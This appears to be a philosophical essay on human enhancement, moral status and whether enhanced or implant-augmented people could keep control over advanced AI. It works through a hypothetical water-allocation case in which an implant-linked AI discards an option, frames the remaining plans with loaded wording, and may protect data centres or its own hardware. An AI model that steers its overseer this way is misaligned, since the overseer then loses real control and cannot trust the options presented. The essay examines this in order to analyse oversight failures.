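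Writers on enhancement often use the word "posthuman" for people near the top of such a ladder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general central capacity far above the most that any current human could reach without new technology. His three general central capacities are healthspan (how long a person stays healthy and active), cognition and emotion. Someone of average intelligence who stayed fit for 300 years would therefore be posthuman. The definition does not require a posthuman to have stopped being human.

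Most proposed enhancements would also fall short of the definition. If IQ follows a bell curve, about 2,300 people alive today have an IQ of at least 175, the level Benson-Tilsen hopes to make possible, so children with that score would not be posthuman in cognition. A score of 220 probably would qualify, because we would not expect anyone in a population of eight billion to have one. *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* repeats Bostrom's suggestion that we try to imagine a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a beetle's. A gap that large raises the question of whether the two kinds of being would still be equals.

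### An argument that some people could outrank others

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it or its interests matter morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Most people think a dog has some moral status and a person has more. Some philosophers suspect that enhancement could produce beings with more still. Agar calls them post-persons, and calls the rest of us mere persons. The argument for their possibility goes like this:

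1. Persons have a higher moral status than other animals.
2. They have it because of their mental capacities, above all practical reason, which is the ability to weigh reasons and act on them.
3. Those capacities could rise far above the present human level.
4. A large enough rise in the capacities that give persons their status would produce a higher status.
5. Therefore some enhanced beings could outrank persons.

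Hardly anyone denies that enhancement could raise people's capacities. One way to resist the conclusion that enhanced people could have a higher moral status than others is to deny that persons have a higher status than animals. On this view, which many utilitarians find attractive, equal interests count equally, whoever has them. We should usually save a person before a dog, but only because the person has more to lose. This view might not protect unenhanced people much. If enhanced people lived longer and richer lives, they would have more to lose, and a hospital with one bed might still have to give it to an enhanced patient.

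### Is personhood the top?

Most defenders of equality accept that persons have higher moral status than animals but deny that greater capacities would raise a person's status further. Buchanan (2011), in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative*, bases this denial on the assumptions that moral status works by a threshold and that a being passes it by having the capacity to be accountable for reasons. He was replying to the philosopher David DeGrazia, who had described enhanced beings with much better character and judgment than ours. Buchanan agrees that such beings would be more admirable than we are, but does not think this would raise their moral status.

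In Buchanan's view, accountability depends on reaching a threshold. Once a being can give reasons and respond to them, others must reason with it and not simply manage it, and reasoning better than that doesn't give it a stronger claim. He points out that people already differ a great deal in how well they reason, yet we don't sort them into moral ranks. An enhanced person would presumably still be a person, with the same moral status as anyone else.

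John Rawls gave this kind of equality a precise form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), using the idea of a range property. A thing either has a range property or lacks it, depending on whether some other quality, which comes in degrees, falls within a certain range. Rawls's example is being inside a circle. Points inside the circle are at different distances from the centre, but they are all equally inside it. For Rawls, the range property that matters for equality is moral personality, the capacity to have a conception of a good life and a sense of justice. He requires only a minimum of each. A better-developed sense of justice doesn't make anyone more of a moral person, and since the range has no upper limit, nobody can leave it by becoming cleverer.

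*Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality* (Floris 2023) describes the problem that range properties are meant to solve, which is why humans should be treated as equals if they have unequal amounts of the property that gives them moral status. A range property shows that equality is consistent with unequal abilities, but not that equality is justified. Passing an exam is a range property, because everyone who reaches the pass mark has equally passed, yet employers may still care whether a candidate got 51 or 99. Defenders of equality therefore need a reason to ignore differences within the range. One common answer is that respecting people involves refusing to grade their minds once they are above the minimum, as a court does when it convicts a thief without considering how clever the victim was.

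Setting the minimum is also a problem. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that wherever one sets it, some being just below will differ only trivially from some being just above. Calling the threshold vague does not help, because the vague zone has edges too. Water's molecular structure explains why it freezes at a particular temperature, but no law of nature fixes how much autonomy makes a person. The paper therefore allows only a modest jump in status at the threshold, so any large difference between two beings on opposite sides must depend mainly on how far each is from it. It concludes that one can't consistently hold both that all persons are equal and that persons rank far above animals.

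That result is awkward for anyone who eats meat and believes in human equality, but it does not show that enhanced people would outrank others. One could keep equality and give up the idea that persons rank far above animals. Choosing between these beliefs becomes harder to avoid once enhanced people exist. For now, people can hold both without much practical trouble, because the cleverest human is much closer in intelligence to an average one than an average human is to a sheep.

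The equality we observe among people now is also a weakness in Buchanan's argument. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible, and argues elsewhere that Buchanan's case against worrying about them fails. He distinguishes two kinds of threshold. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in capacity affects status, however large. Above a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference, but a very large one might. We would expect to see equality among people now with either kind, so it can't be evidence that the threshold is strong.

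Agar illustrates weak thresholds with a Spanish school that sorts its students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two intermediate students can differ noticeably and still belong in the same class, but a student who improves enough moves up. If personhood works like the intermediate class, there could be a class above it. Agar suggests calling an improvement moderate if it stays within the whole observed human range, so even on his view a child with an IQ of 175 would be in the same class as everyone else.

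### The case for a class above

Buchanan also objects that nobody has said what the higher threshold would be, and he finds the claim unconvincing until someone does. Agar replies that we should expect this failure. If a special form of reasoning made a being a post-person, anyone who really understood that reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would then be a post-person too. He compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. Someone who can't reproduce the main steps of the proof with pencil and paper has only heard that the theorem is true and doesn't truly understand it.

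Agar therefore proposes that we defer to cognitively superior beings about whether they have a higher status, provided they are sincere. He admits that it still seems absurd to him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. The comparison is not very reassuring, because mathematicians gain nothing from the value of 0.999 recurring, and a patient student can check the proof. Enhanced people would benefit from claiming a higher status, and could be biased even if they were sincere, yet by hypothesis nobody else could check the claim.

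Besides his argument from deference, Agar gives an inductive argument, which reasons from observed cases to unobserved ones. We know of three levels of moral status: rocks have none, sentient animals have some and persons have more. Practical reason seems to have no upper limit, because it resembles mathematics, where there is always more to know, rather than English, which a person could in principle know completely. Because the range of minds we have met includes three levels, and the range above it is unlimited, he thinks it unlikely that we occupy the top level. He considers this argument stronger than the one for intelligent life on other planets, which starts from a single observed case.

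Mihailov and Dragomir (2018), in *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?*, reply that Agar has less evidence than it seems. Rocks have no interests, so it makes little sense to say that they have a status of zero, and without them only two levels remain. Mihailov and Dragomir also object that induction normally goes from some members of a kind to others of the same kind, as when we expect tomorrow's sunrise because of past ones. The argument for life elsewhere does this, since it infers more cases of intelligent life from one case, but Agar goes from two kinds of status to a third kind that nobody has observed or can describe.

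Mihailov and Dragomir allow that a looser induction could work if status had risen step by step with a single capacity. If *Homo sapiens* had a higher status than *Homo erectus* because it had more of the same abilities, we could reasonably expect the trend to continue. But animals have their status because they can feel pleasure and pain, while persons have theirs because they can reason, so the two levels don't form a trend. Mihailov and Dragomir add that, in practice, moral progress has tended to bring more beings up to equal status, as with the rights of women, children and disabled people, and has not created new ranks above it.

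The objection seems right that two levels of moral status with different foundations don't make a third likely. But it doesn't rule out post-persons, and the difference between feeling and reasoning even suggests how they might come about. Perhaps a new status would require a new kind of capacity, not just more of an old one.

McMahan considers supra-persons, whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He suspects Buchanan is right that simply having more of our present capacities would not raise anyone's moral status. But our reason and self-consciousness emerged when evolution improved simpler capacities that animals already had, and further improvement might produce new capacities that do raise it. He speculates that supra-persons might have a strong form of free will that humans only believe they have. Or they might directly experience other people's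 mental states while still reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us.

McMahan admits that these speculations prove nothing. He also finds the opposite view, that we are safely above every animal and no possible being is above us, "too congenial to be true". Its congeniality is a good reason to distrust our confidence in it, and enhanced people's confidence in their own superiority is suspect for the same reason.

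### What a higher status would permit

McMahan argues that inviolability comes in degrees, so a higher being could have more of it than persons do. People often say that persons are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice one for the benefit of others, and if this holds without exception, it is hard to see what more a higher being could have. McMahan answers that hardly anyone believes it does. Most people accept that killing one innocent person could be permissible if it were the only way to save enough others, and they disagree mainly about how many is enough.

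Suppose, following his example, that we all set the figure at about a thousand. Because supra-persons would have so much to lose, it might then be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save only 950 or 900 of them. Killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

On these numbers, ordinary people would lose little, because such emergencies are rare. Agar expects them to lose much more, because he also considers supreme opportunities, in which a sacrifice brings a great benefit rather than preventing a disaster. We allow lethal medical experiments on rhesus monkeys but not on people, even when the benefits would be enormous. If persons are protected from such sacrifices only because no being has higher moral status, creating post-persons would remove that protection. Post-persons could then use mere persons as laboratory animals without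 acting immorally. Agar concludes that we should not risk creating beings with such claims on us, since we have no duty to create them.

The danger depends on why persons have their present protection. If they have it because they can reason, the arrival of someone better at reasoning doesn't change it. Sandler takes a similar view: unenhanced people would keep the same rights and dignity because their own capacities would be the same as before. A reader of his essay raised the case of ordinary chickens living among chickens enhanced to the level of chimpanzees, where the ordinary ones might have to wait when food ran short. Sandler accepted that new beings with strong claims could reduce what others should receive, and compared this to sharing a fixed stock of goods among more people. Receiving a smaller share of food is much less serious than the loss of protection that Agar describes.

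Douglas objects to Agar's prediction on different grounds. Human existence has been bad for monkeys, but humans often treat them wrongly, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would always treat us rightly. The proper comparison is with a world in which humans had only ever treated monkeys as morality allows. If morality required generous compensation for any harm, monkeys might be no worse off in that world than if humans had never existed.

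Douglas thinks creating post-persons might be justified even if ordinary people ended up worse off. He imagines a godlike observer who can add persons to a world that contains only other animals. The animals would suffer as a result, but it isn't obvious that the observer should leave the world without persons, whose lives can be so rich. He also suggests that enhancement need not worsen the distribution of immunity to permissible harm across all beings, even if unenhanced people have less of it. To illustrate with McMahan's figures, suppose there are a hundred people, each of whom may be killed only to save 1,000 others. Ten become supra-persons and their threshold rises to 2,000, while the threshold for the other ninety falls to 950. The average rises from 1,000 to 1,055, but ninety people have less protection than before.

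Whether that is acceptable depends on whether one looks at the whole distribution or at the people who lose by it. The representative standard requires justifying the change to those people. They could fairly ask who had agreed to it, and citing a better average would not answer that question.

### Could enhancement lower status?

Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, argues that radical enhancement would lower a person's moral status rather than raise it. In his view, status should depend on vulnerability, so the more easily a being can suffer harm, the more protection it deserves. He expects radically enhanced people to control their own mental states directly, perhaps by optogenetics, a technique that uses light to switch particular brain cells on or off. They could then turn down pain, fear and boredom, which would make them less vulnerable than other people.

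He illustrates this with two hospitals that can each supply an organ for a dying patient. One uses anaesthetics and the other does not. Other things being equal, the organ should come from the hospital where the donor will feel nothing. An enhanced donor has a built-in anaesthetic, so Gray thinks we should prefer the enhanced donor too. On a sinking ship, he would put unenhanced passengers in the lifeboats first, because they would suffer the cold and terror of drowning and enhanced passengers would not have to.

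These examples show that we have reason to spare people pain, but not that some people matter more than others. A few people are born unable to feel pain, and a doctor may reasonably give the last dose of morphine to someone else, but nobody concludes that their lives matter less. Drowning also takes away the rest of a person's life, and an enhanced person may have more of it to lose. Gray answers that enhanced people will already have packed more into their years, but this is an argument about fair shares of life and has little to do with vulnerability.

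His argument also depends on the type of enhancement. Genes that improve reasoning need not give anyone control over fear, so a member of the commissioned team might understand a superintelligence perfectly and still fear it. Gray's claim applies better to people with implants, if implants ever gain the powers he imagines. But people who could switch off their own fear might be less careful with risks that everyone else shared.

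### From human controllers to human control

The gains seriously proposed so far don't put the first requirement in doubt. A researcher with human parents and an IQ of 175 is human by descent and by capacity, can have children with other humans, and lies within the range where even Agar expects no change in status. The commissioned team would therefore be human, and so would the voluntary class for its first several generations. After twenty generations, or after a change that separated the class from everyone else, the criteria would start to give different results, and people who cared about the answer would have to say why they wanted human controllers.

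Even if enhanced people had higher moral status than others, that would not entitle them to rule. Moral status is about how much a being's interests and rights count. A newborn baby has the same moral status as a prime minister but cannot vote. If an enhanced person's life counted for twice as much as someone else's, that might be a reason to rescue the enhanced person first, but it wouldn't give them authority over others. The claim that enhanced people should rule because they have better judgement is separate and would need its own defence.

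Equal status also does not guarantee anyone a share in decisions. Buchanan worries about this, although he doubts that post-persons are possible. Gray recounts a comparison in which unenhanced people are like children who can play Go Fish, and enhanced people are like adults who want to play bridge. The adults do not think the children matter less, but the children can't play bridge, so the adults leave them out or look after them. If only enhanced people could run advanced AI, unenhanced people might keep all their rights as persons and still have no part in the decisions that shaped their lives.

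Gray is more hopeful. He expects enhanced people to see why others need to contribute and to have the patience to play at a lower level, since they could switch off their boredom. He may be right, but unenhanced people would then take part only because the enhanced had chosen to be patient. That is still domination in Pettit's sense, because the enhanced could change their minds.

The first requirement is therefore much easier to meet than the third, attribution. Three hundred people picked at random would be as human as anyone else, but the orders they gave a superintelligence would be their own and not humanity's, and cognitive enhancement would not change that.

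## If the enhancement is itself a machine, who is in control?

A gene or drug alters a person's brain, but the brain still makes the decisions. If an implant connects the brain to an AI system, the AI may make some of them. The 3,000 implant owners are as human as anyone else, so they meet the first requirement of the human-control test. Effective control is harder for them to achieve, because an owner could give every order without really deciding on any of them.

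### The case for merging with AI

Most people who argue for such implants see them as a way to keep humans in control. Elon Musk, a co-founder of Neuralink, said in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017) that people would either be left behind, "like a house cat or something", or find a way to merge with AI. His argument is about bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between a person and a machine each second. Teslarati reports his estimate that a person types at about 10 bits per second, while a computer communicates at a trillion. He says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024) that, because of this difference in speed, an AI communicating with a person would be like someone talking to a tree.

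Musk expects AI to carry on without people if they communicate too slowly, and he thinks it is more likely to turn against us the more separate it is from us. He says that with a fast enough link, the AI would feel like part of its owner. When it solved a problem, the owner would think "I got it", just as a hungry person thinks "I'm hungry" rather than "my brain is hungry".

Sam Altman made a related argument in his 2017 blog post "The Merge". *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes his view that humans can either work out how to merge successfully or be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Altman thought two species competing to dominate the planet would come into conflict, so he wanted everyone on "one team", as The Debrief reports. The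 futurist Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s.

Altman also wrote that the merge had already begun, and gave as evidence that "our phones control us" (quoted in Dazed's *Braaains*). This seems a poor argument for a closer connection, because if a phone can control its owner, a device in the brain could presumably do so more easily.

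Musk also assumes that implants will be common. He told Wait But Why that he imagined billions of people with AI extensions making decisions together. He said it would be fine if everyone came from Superman's home planet, but not if there were only one Superman and he had Hitler's personality. A world with three thousand implant owners would be much closer to the second case. Torres thinks the second case is also more likely, because the billionaires who want to merge with AI would never let everyone else join them. Implants also require brain surgery, so they may not spread to billions of people as phones did.

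### The bottleneck

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) raises the main objection to merging with AI. A person with an implant may at first do better than either a person or an AI alone. But the AI keeps improving while the brain does not, so the person eventually becomes "nothing but a bottleneck". Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, expects the human part to then lose its share of control, either explicitly or because it can no longer keep up.

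Suppose a decision takes a minute of computing and a minute of human thought. Leaving out the human would make the decision twice as fast. If the AI becomes a thousand times faster, leaving out the human would make the decision about a thousand times faster. The temptation to leave out the human therefore grows as the AI gets faster, even if human judgment stays just as good.

More bandwidth helps less than Musk's argument suggests. He thinks implants might increase human output by three to six orders of magnitude. Starting from 10 bits per second, even a millionfold increase would leave people 100,000 times slower than a computer communicating at a trillion bits per second. When Wait But Why raised the difference in thinking speed, Musk conceded that bandwidth would not solve everything but called it "directionally correct". That seems fair, but a faster connection doesn't help much if the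 delay comes from thinking. If an owner needs a minute to weigh up a plan, receiving the plan sooner won't shorten that minute.

Competition can remove the human part from decisions without anyone ordering it. If two implant owners compete in the same market, the one whose implant acts without waiting for approval will usually win. The other will start approving decisions in batches, and later by default. After a few years, both might still have the right to veto any decision but no longer use it.

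Yampolskiy accepts that genetic enhancement might make the brain itself more capable, but none of the gains seriously proposed so far would let a brain keep up with a machine that had become a thousand times faster.

### Can the human part supply the goals?

The best reply to the bottleneck objection is that people don't need to do much of the computation if they decide what it is for. Musk made this argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast, calling humans a possible "source of will". He compared the AI to the cortex, the part of the brain that thinks and plans. The cortex is much more capable than the limbic system, which produces hunger, fear and desire, but most of its work serves those drives. An AI might serve its owner's brain in the same way.

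Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees controls the temperature of the house while doing almost none of the work of heating it. But that person has an exact goal, can feel whether the room is warm, and can change the setting. An implant owner who wants people to flourish has a much vaguer goal, and may not be able to tell whether the AI is achieving it.

Yampolskiy uses a self-driving car to illustrate four ways a machine can handle a person's goal. Suppose a passenger tells the car to stop. Under explicit control, it stops in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and drives to a gym, because exercise would be good for the passenger. Delegated control still serves the passenger's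 interests, but the passenger no longer decides where the car goes.

A house cat is also a source of will. Its owners buy the food it likes and open the door when it cries, but they decide where it lives and whether it has kittens. Musk adds that being a house cat would be a good outcome. It may well be better than extinction, but people in that position would not control the AI.

His comparison with the brain has another weakness. A person's cortex and limbic system develop and die together, and nobody else owns either of them. A company may have trained an AI system for the company's own purposes, and the system may be able to change what the person who owns it wants. If that person's goals are hard to meet, replacing them with easier ones would satisfy the person just as well.

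### Tracking and tracing

Whether supplying goals amounts to control depends on how those goals affect what the machine does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give two necessary conditions for a system to be under meaningful human control. They developed the conditions mainly for autonomous weapons, but the conditions suit implants well because they come from a theory of when people control their own actions.

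Under that theory, by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it, so the process doesn't respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's.

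The first condition for machines is tracking, which means the system must respond to the relevant human reasons. It does so only if it would have acted differently had those reasons, or the relevant facts, been different, so getting the right result once is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

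The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects. This understanding can come before the action. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to think clearly at the time of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

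### A decision about water

Suppose an implant owner runs a region's water supply. In a normal summer, farms use 60 units of water, a city uses 30 and data centres use 10. This year a drought leaves only 80 units. The AI linked to her implant finds three plans that stay within that limit.

| Plan | Farms | City | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 48 | 24 | 8 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 0 |

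The AI discards Plan C as impractical. It ranks Plan A first and describes it as "a targeted saving", but describes Plan B as "rationing for every household". The two options come to her much as her own ideas do. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* compares Musk's proposal to having Google's search suggestions appear inside your head. Plan A feels right to her, and she approves it in four seconds.

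Her approval alone shows very little about whether she is in control. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) gives several reasons why military operators who approve a machine's proposals may not control it: they have limited information and little time, the way the proposals are presented can bias them, and people tend to accept what an automated system offers. All of these reasons apply to her.

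To check tracking, we can ask what would have happened if she had cared most about the farmers. She would have wanted Plan C, but she never saw it. In *Many roads lead to Rome*, a 2022 interview study, a doctor similarly complained that diagnostic AI "only shows me one road". She could still have chosen Plan B, which gives the farms 8 more units than Plan A. But if the ranking and wording would have led her to Plan A whatever she cared about, the decision did not track her reasons.

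Someone could measure her influence over such choices by taking a hundred past decisions with two options each, wording the options neutrally and presenting them to her in random order. If she chose on the merits, she would pick the first option about half the time. If she picked it 95 times, the order would be determining most of her choices. The order has to be random because a faithful assistant would put her favourite first, and she would then often pick the first option anyway. This test would not reveal options the AI discarded, like Plan C, so someone would also have to review those.

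Even her approval has to pass through the machine. OpenAI, in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), announced that it was funding a brain-interface company that Altman had co-founded, and said that such interfaces would benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. Suppose the AI expects her to approve 95 per cent of plans like this one, and the implant reads a yes or a no correctly 80 per cent of the time. She thinks no, and the implant reads no. The chance that she meant no is then:

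(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.17

A system that acted on the most likely interpretation would record a yes. Her refusal would be recorded only if the implant read her more reliably than the AI could predict her. This supports Musk's case for better connections, because if the implant were 99 per cent accurate, the chance that she meant no would rise to 84 per cent. A physical confirmation button would also help.

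Tracing doesn't depend on how long she took to approve the plan. She may have spent a month before the drought learning how the AI ranks plans and testing it on past summers. If she also accepted the blame for whatever it did, her four-second approval would rest on a proper understanding. This answers part of the bottleneck objection, since people can do much of the work of control in advance and at their own speed. But her preparation covers only the version she studied, and the AI may change faster than she can learn.

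The people who understand the AI can also be different from the person who accepts responsibility for it. The maker's engineers may know that the AI tends to discard plans that close data centres, but regard the water supply as her responsibility. She may accept full responsibility but believe that she sees every workable plan. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that nobody meets the tracing condition in that case, even though everyone is honest and competent at their own job.

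Their tracking condition requires the reasons to be human but leaves open whose they must be. If the AI protected the data centres because the maker's managers had told it to, the water supply would still be under human control, but the managers would be the ones controlling it. If its training had unintentionally given it a tendency to protect its own hardware, no human would be controlling that part of the decision. In either case, she would see the same two options, and Plan A would feel just as right to her.

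### What implant users feel

Studies of people who use brain-computer interfaces give some reason to doubt that an owner would notice if her decisions were not her own. However, nobody has yet studied an implant that makes plans for its user.

The closest case is a device that warned people with epilepsy of coming seizures. Surgeons in Australia implanted it in 15 people, and an algorithm learned each patient's brain activity and sent warnings to a handheld unit. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the patients for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017). Four felt more confident or more in control. One ignored the device, and one became depressed and said that its constant warnings made her feel she had no control.

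One of the four said the device "became me". She also said that with it she could do anything and nothing could stop her. Gilbert and colleagues list this among possible signs of a distorted view of one's own abilities, and note that such reports can't show how much control a patient really has. The device only gave warnings, and the patient decided how to respond. If even a device like that could feel like part of a person, people might find it very hard to tell plans supplied by a device from their own thinking.

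People also tend to take responsibility for what their devices do. For *What is it like to use a BCI?* (2020), Kögel, Jox and Friedrich interviewed nine people who used brain-computer interfaces for medical reasons. *Consent in flux* (2026) draws on those interviews to argue that users come to treat a device as part of themselves. The interviewees tended to blame themselves when the device made a mistake, and one recalled getting cross with themselves for not concentrating properly.

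Experiments with false feedback provide stronger evidence, because the researchers know who was in control. People try to move something by imagining a movement, and the computer sometimes moves it regardless of their brain signals. *Mine Works Better* reviews several such studies and reports that people felt they were causing actions they had no control over. In one study, people rated their sense of agency over a robot's movements at 3.1 out of 7 when it responded correctly 80 per cent of the time. When false successes raised the apparent rate to 90 per cent, the rating rose to 4.6.

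People can sometimes tell that they are not fully in control of a device. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (2025), all seven users of a headset that reads brain signals through the scalp said they had only partial or low control, and some gave part of the credit to an algorithm. People seem to notice when a device works badly, but the danger for an implant owner is a device that works smoothly, because then nothing prompts her to ask where a decision came from.

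An implant might even be able to detect whether its owner would notice its influence. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (2025) describes a paralysed man who moved his hand through an implant and rated how much each movement felt like his own. Signals in his motor cortex varied with his ratings. This evidence comes from one person making simple hand movements, but if similar signals exist for ideas, an AI could learn which of its suggestions felt like the owner's own.

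Some existing implants also act on the brain without the patient approving each change. Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses, and adaptive versions adjust the current automatically in response to brain activity. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57 per cent of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One thought that patients might mind a device adjusting their mood more than one adjusting a tremor, because a tremor doesn't feel like part of who they are.

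These treatments also show how people can safely share control with a machine. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025) describes eight patients whose devices adjusted the current only within fixed limits, such as 1.8 to 2.8 milliamps for one side of one patient's brain. The device reacts faster than any doctor could, but within a range that a doctor can understand and defend. Equivalent limits are much harder to identify for a device that suggests how to run a water supply.

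### Who can change the implant

Parkinson's patients do not fully control their own deep brain stimulators. *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner et al., 2021), which draws on interviews with 52 patients, explains that patients can turn the device on and off, while a clinical team adjusts the settings based on what patients report. Patients accept this because both they and the team want their condition to improve. The interests of an implant's owner and its manufacturer may be less closely aligned.

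The implant's manufacturer could have three kinds of power over its user. If the manufacturer can read the implant's data, it may learn what she is going to decide and which arguments persuade her. If it can update the software, it can change which options she sees and how attractive they feel. If it can switch the implant off, it can threaten to take away abilities that she needs for her job and may think of as part of herself.

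The epilepsy trial shows how much the last of these can matter. When NeuroVista, the company that made the device, ran out of money, the woman who had said that it became her had to give it up, though she badly wanted to keep it. Nobody meant her any harm, but a company that wanted something from its users would have a great deal of leverage.

Erler and Müller (2025) warn in *AI as IA* that a company could program an AI adviser to nudge people towards choices that benefit the company or its partners. An outsider who broke into the system could do the same. The Wait But Why article calls hacking the scariest possibility it discusses, because a hacker might change how someone votes without that person knowing. Good security and laws on brain data could reduce both risks, but the maker would still need a way to fix faults, and the maker or a hacker could use the same channel to make other changes.

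If all 3,000 owners use the same software, a single update reaches all of them. They might disagree in public and think of themselves as rivals while the same ranking rules shaped what each of them considered. In Pettit's sense, the maker would dominate the owners even if it never misused its power, and through them it would dominate everyone who depended on their decisions. The maker might also have an interest in the AI systems that the owners oversee. OpenAI is funding Merge Labs and will work with it on AI models, so people might one day oversee OpenAI's systems using an implant that OpenAI had helped to build.

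### Tool or channel

An implant is its owner's tool if what happens depends on her reasons. This requires that the decision would have been different if her values had been different, that she can find out which options the AI discarded, and that she understood how it worked before she relied on it. She must also be able to refuse an update or switch the implant off without losing her position. She can meet all these conditions while doing hardly any of the computation herself.

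If they fail, she is passing on the decisions of somebody or something else. When those decisions follow the maker's instructions, the maker's managers are in control. Control by a dozen managers could then meet the weak standard, although the public might believe that 3,000 owners were in charge. When the decisions follow tendencies that no human chose or understands, the arrangement doesn't meet even the weak standard.

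The owner of an implant could test whether she is in control by switching it off for a week and reviewing the decisions she made with it on. If she can follow her reasons and still agrees with them, that is good evidence that the decisions were hers. But the more the implant adds to her abilities, the less of her own reasoning she will be able to follow without it, because she will face the same comprehension gap as someone who was never enhanced.

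## Can control by a small group be control by humanity?

Even if the enhanced people who direct AI are human, and their decisions really do determine what the systems do, those decisions might still be only their own. A few people can act for many, as when an ambassador's signature on a treaty commits a whole country. But a burglar who ties up a family does not act for the household, even if he looks after their home. Whether an enhanced group is more like the ambassador or the burglar depends partly on why people want humans to control AI at all.

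### Why people want humans in control

Many people want humans to control AI for protection. A superintelligence with its own aims might use up the land, energy and air that people need, whereas human controllers would need those things too. This reason supports only the weak standard, because 300 kind people in control could keep everyone safe and well fed. A reliably kind AI would protect people just as well, so protection doesn't strictly require human controllers either.

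People may also want self-government. Most adults would rather manage their own money than let a wiser relative do it, and they may feel the same way about how AI changes the world. A group can't give other people self-government by deciding well for them. People who can't replace their rulers don't govern themselves, so anyone who values self-government should insist on at least the representative standard. If everyone has an equal claim to a say, self-government supports the equal-share standard.

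Human control could also be insurance against error. Suppose a ruling group has a 1 per cent chance each year of making a disastrous mistake or turning selfish. The chance that it does so at least once in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. If other people can replace the group quickly, they may lose only a year or two, but if nobody can, the damage may be permanent. For control to provide this insurance, other people must be able to challenge the group. They don't need equal votes, because a court or a rival government might also be able to correct it. Correction works best if the people doing it think differently from the group, since otherwise they may miss the same mistakes.

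An enhanced group that was kind but answered to nobody might satisfy someone who cared only about protection, as long as it stayed kind. It would not satisfy anyone who wanted self-government or insurance.

### A kind group that nobody can stop

Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) adds that the choice is free only if no doorkeeper could close the doors. If a doorkeeper could close them, people would be able to walk through only because the doorkeeper let them.

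Domination is worse if the powerful party could interfere easily and at little risk, and if its power will last. A mugger has power over a victim for a few minutes, while a group with an inherited advantage might have power over everyone else for centuries. Pettit also counts misleading people about their options as interference. People who controlled the systems everyone else used to learn about the world could do this very easily.

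Good results don't remove domination. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, recalls that the British Parliament repealed an unpopular tax on its American colonies in 1766 while declaring that it had full power to make laws binding them. The colonists were still angry, because Parliament could impose another tax whenever it liked.

Good character doesn't remove domination either. A virtuous ruler is more reliable than one who is in a kind mood, but can still be corrupted or have moments of weakness, and Pettit thinks it fantastical to suppose otherwise. Enhancement might make it less fantastical, if engineers could give people a character that power did not corrupt. But Pettit also imagines a robot ruler designed to do whatever citizens might wish. Unless later generations could decide whether to keep the robot, he argues, they would be living under the will of the people who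 had installed it. The same would apply to incorruptible humans whom nobody could remove.

Pettit proposes two tests for domination. Under the eyeball test, people are free if they can look others in the eye without a power imbalance giving them good reason for fear or deference. The tough-luck test applies to governments. Every law disappoints somebody, and those people should have reason to think they were just unlucky, rather than subject to a will hostile or indifferent to them. A government can pass only if its citizens share equally in controlling it, which requires legal limits on what officials may do, ways to challenge decisions in the courts, the media and the streets, and a say in who holds office.

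Suppose 300 enhanced people run the AI systems that distribute the world's electricity. They cut a fishing town's supply by a third because a vaccine factory needs the power. They are right to do so and are sorry about it. The townspeople can write to the group, but they can't appeal to anyone else, understand the calculation behind the cut or remove the group from power.

A fisherman who meets one of the 300 on the quay has good reason to defer to her, because next year's electricity depends on her, so the group fails the eyeball test. It also fails the tough-luck test, because residents have only the group's word that their interests counted as much as anyone else's. The group fails both tests even though nobody has behaved badly, and a kinder group would fail them too.

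Pettit imagines a ruling committee that bases every decision on considerations that everyone accepts as relevant. It would still dominate people, because nothing forces it to keep deciding that way. Institutions open equally to everyone would help if they made it very hard for the committee to decide any other way.

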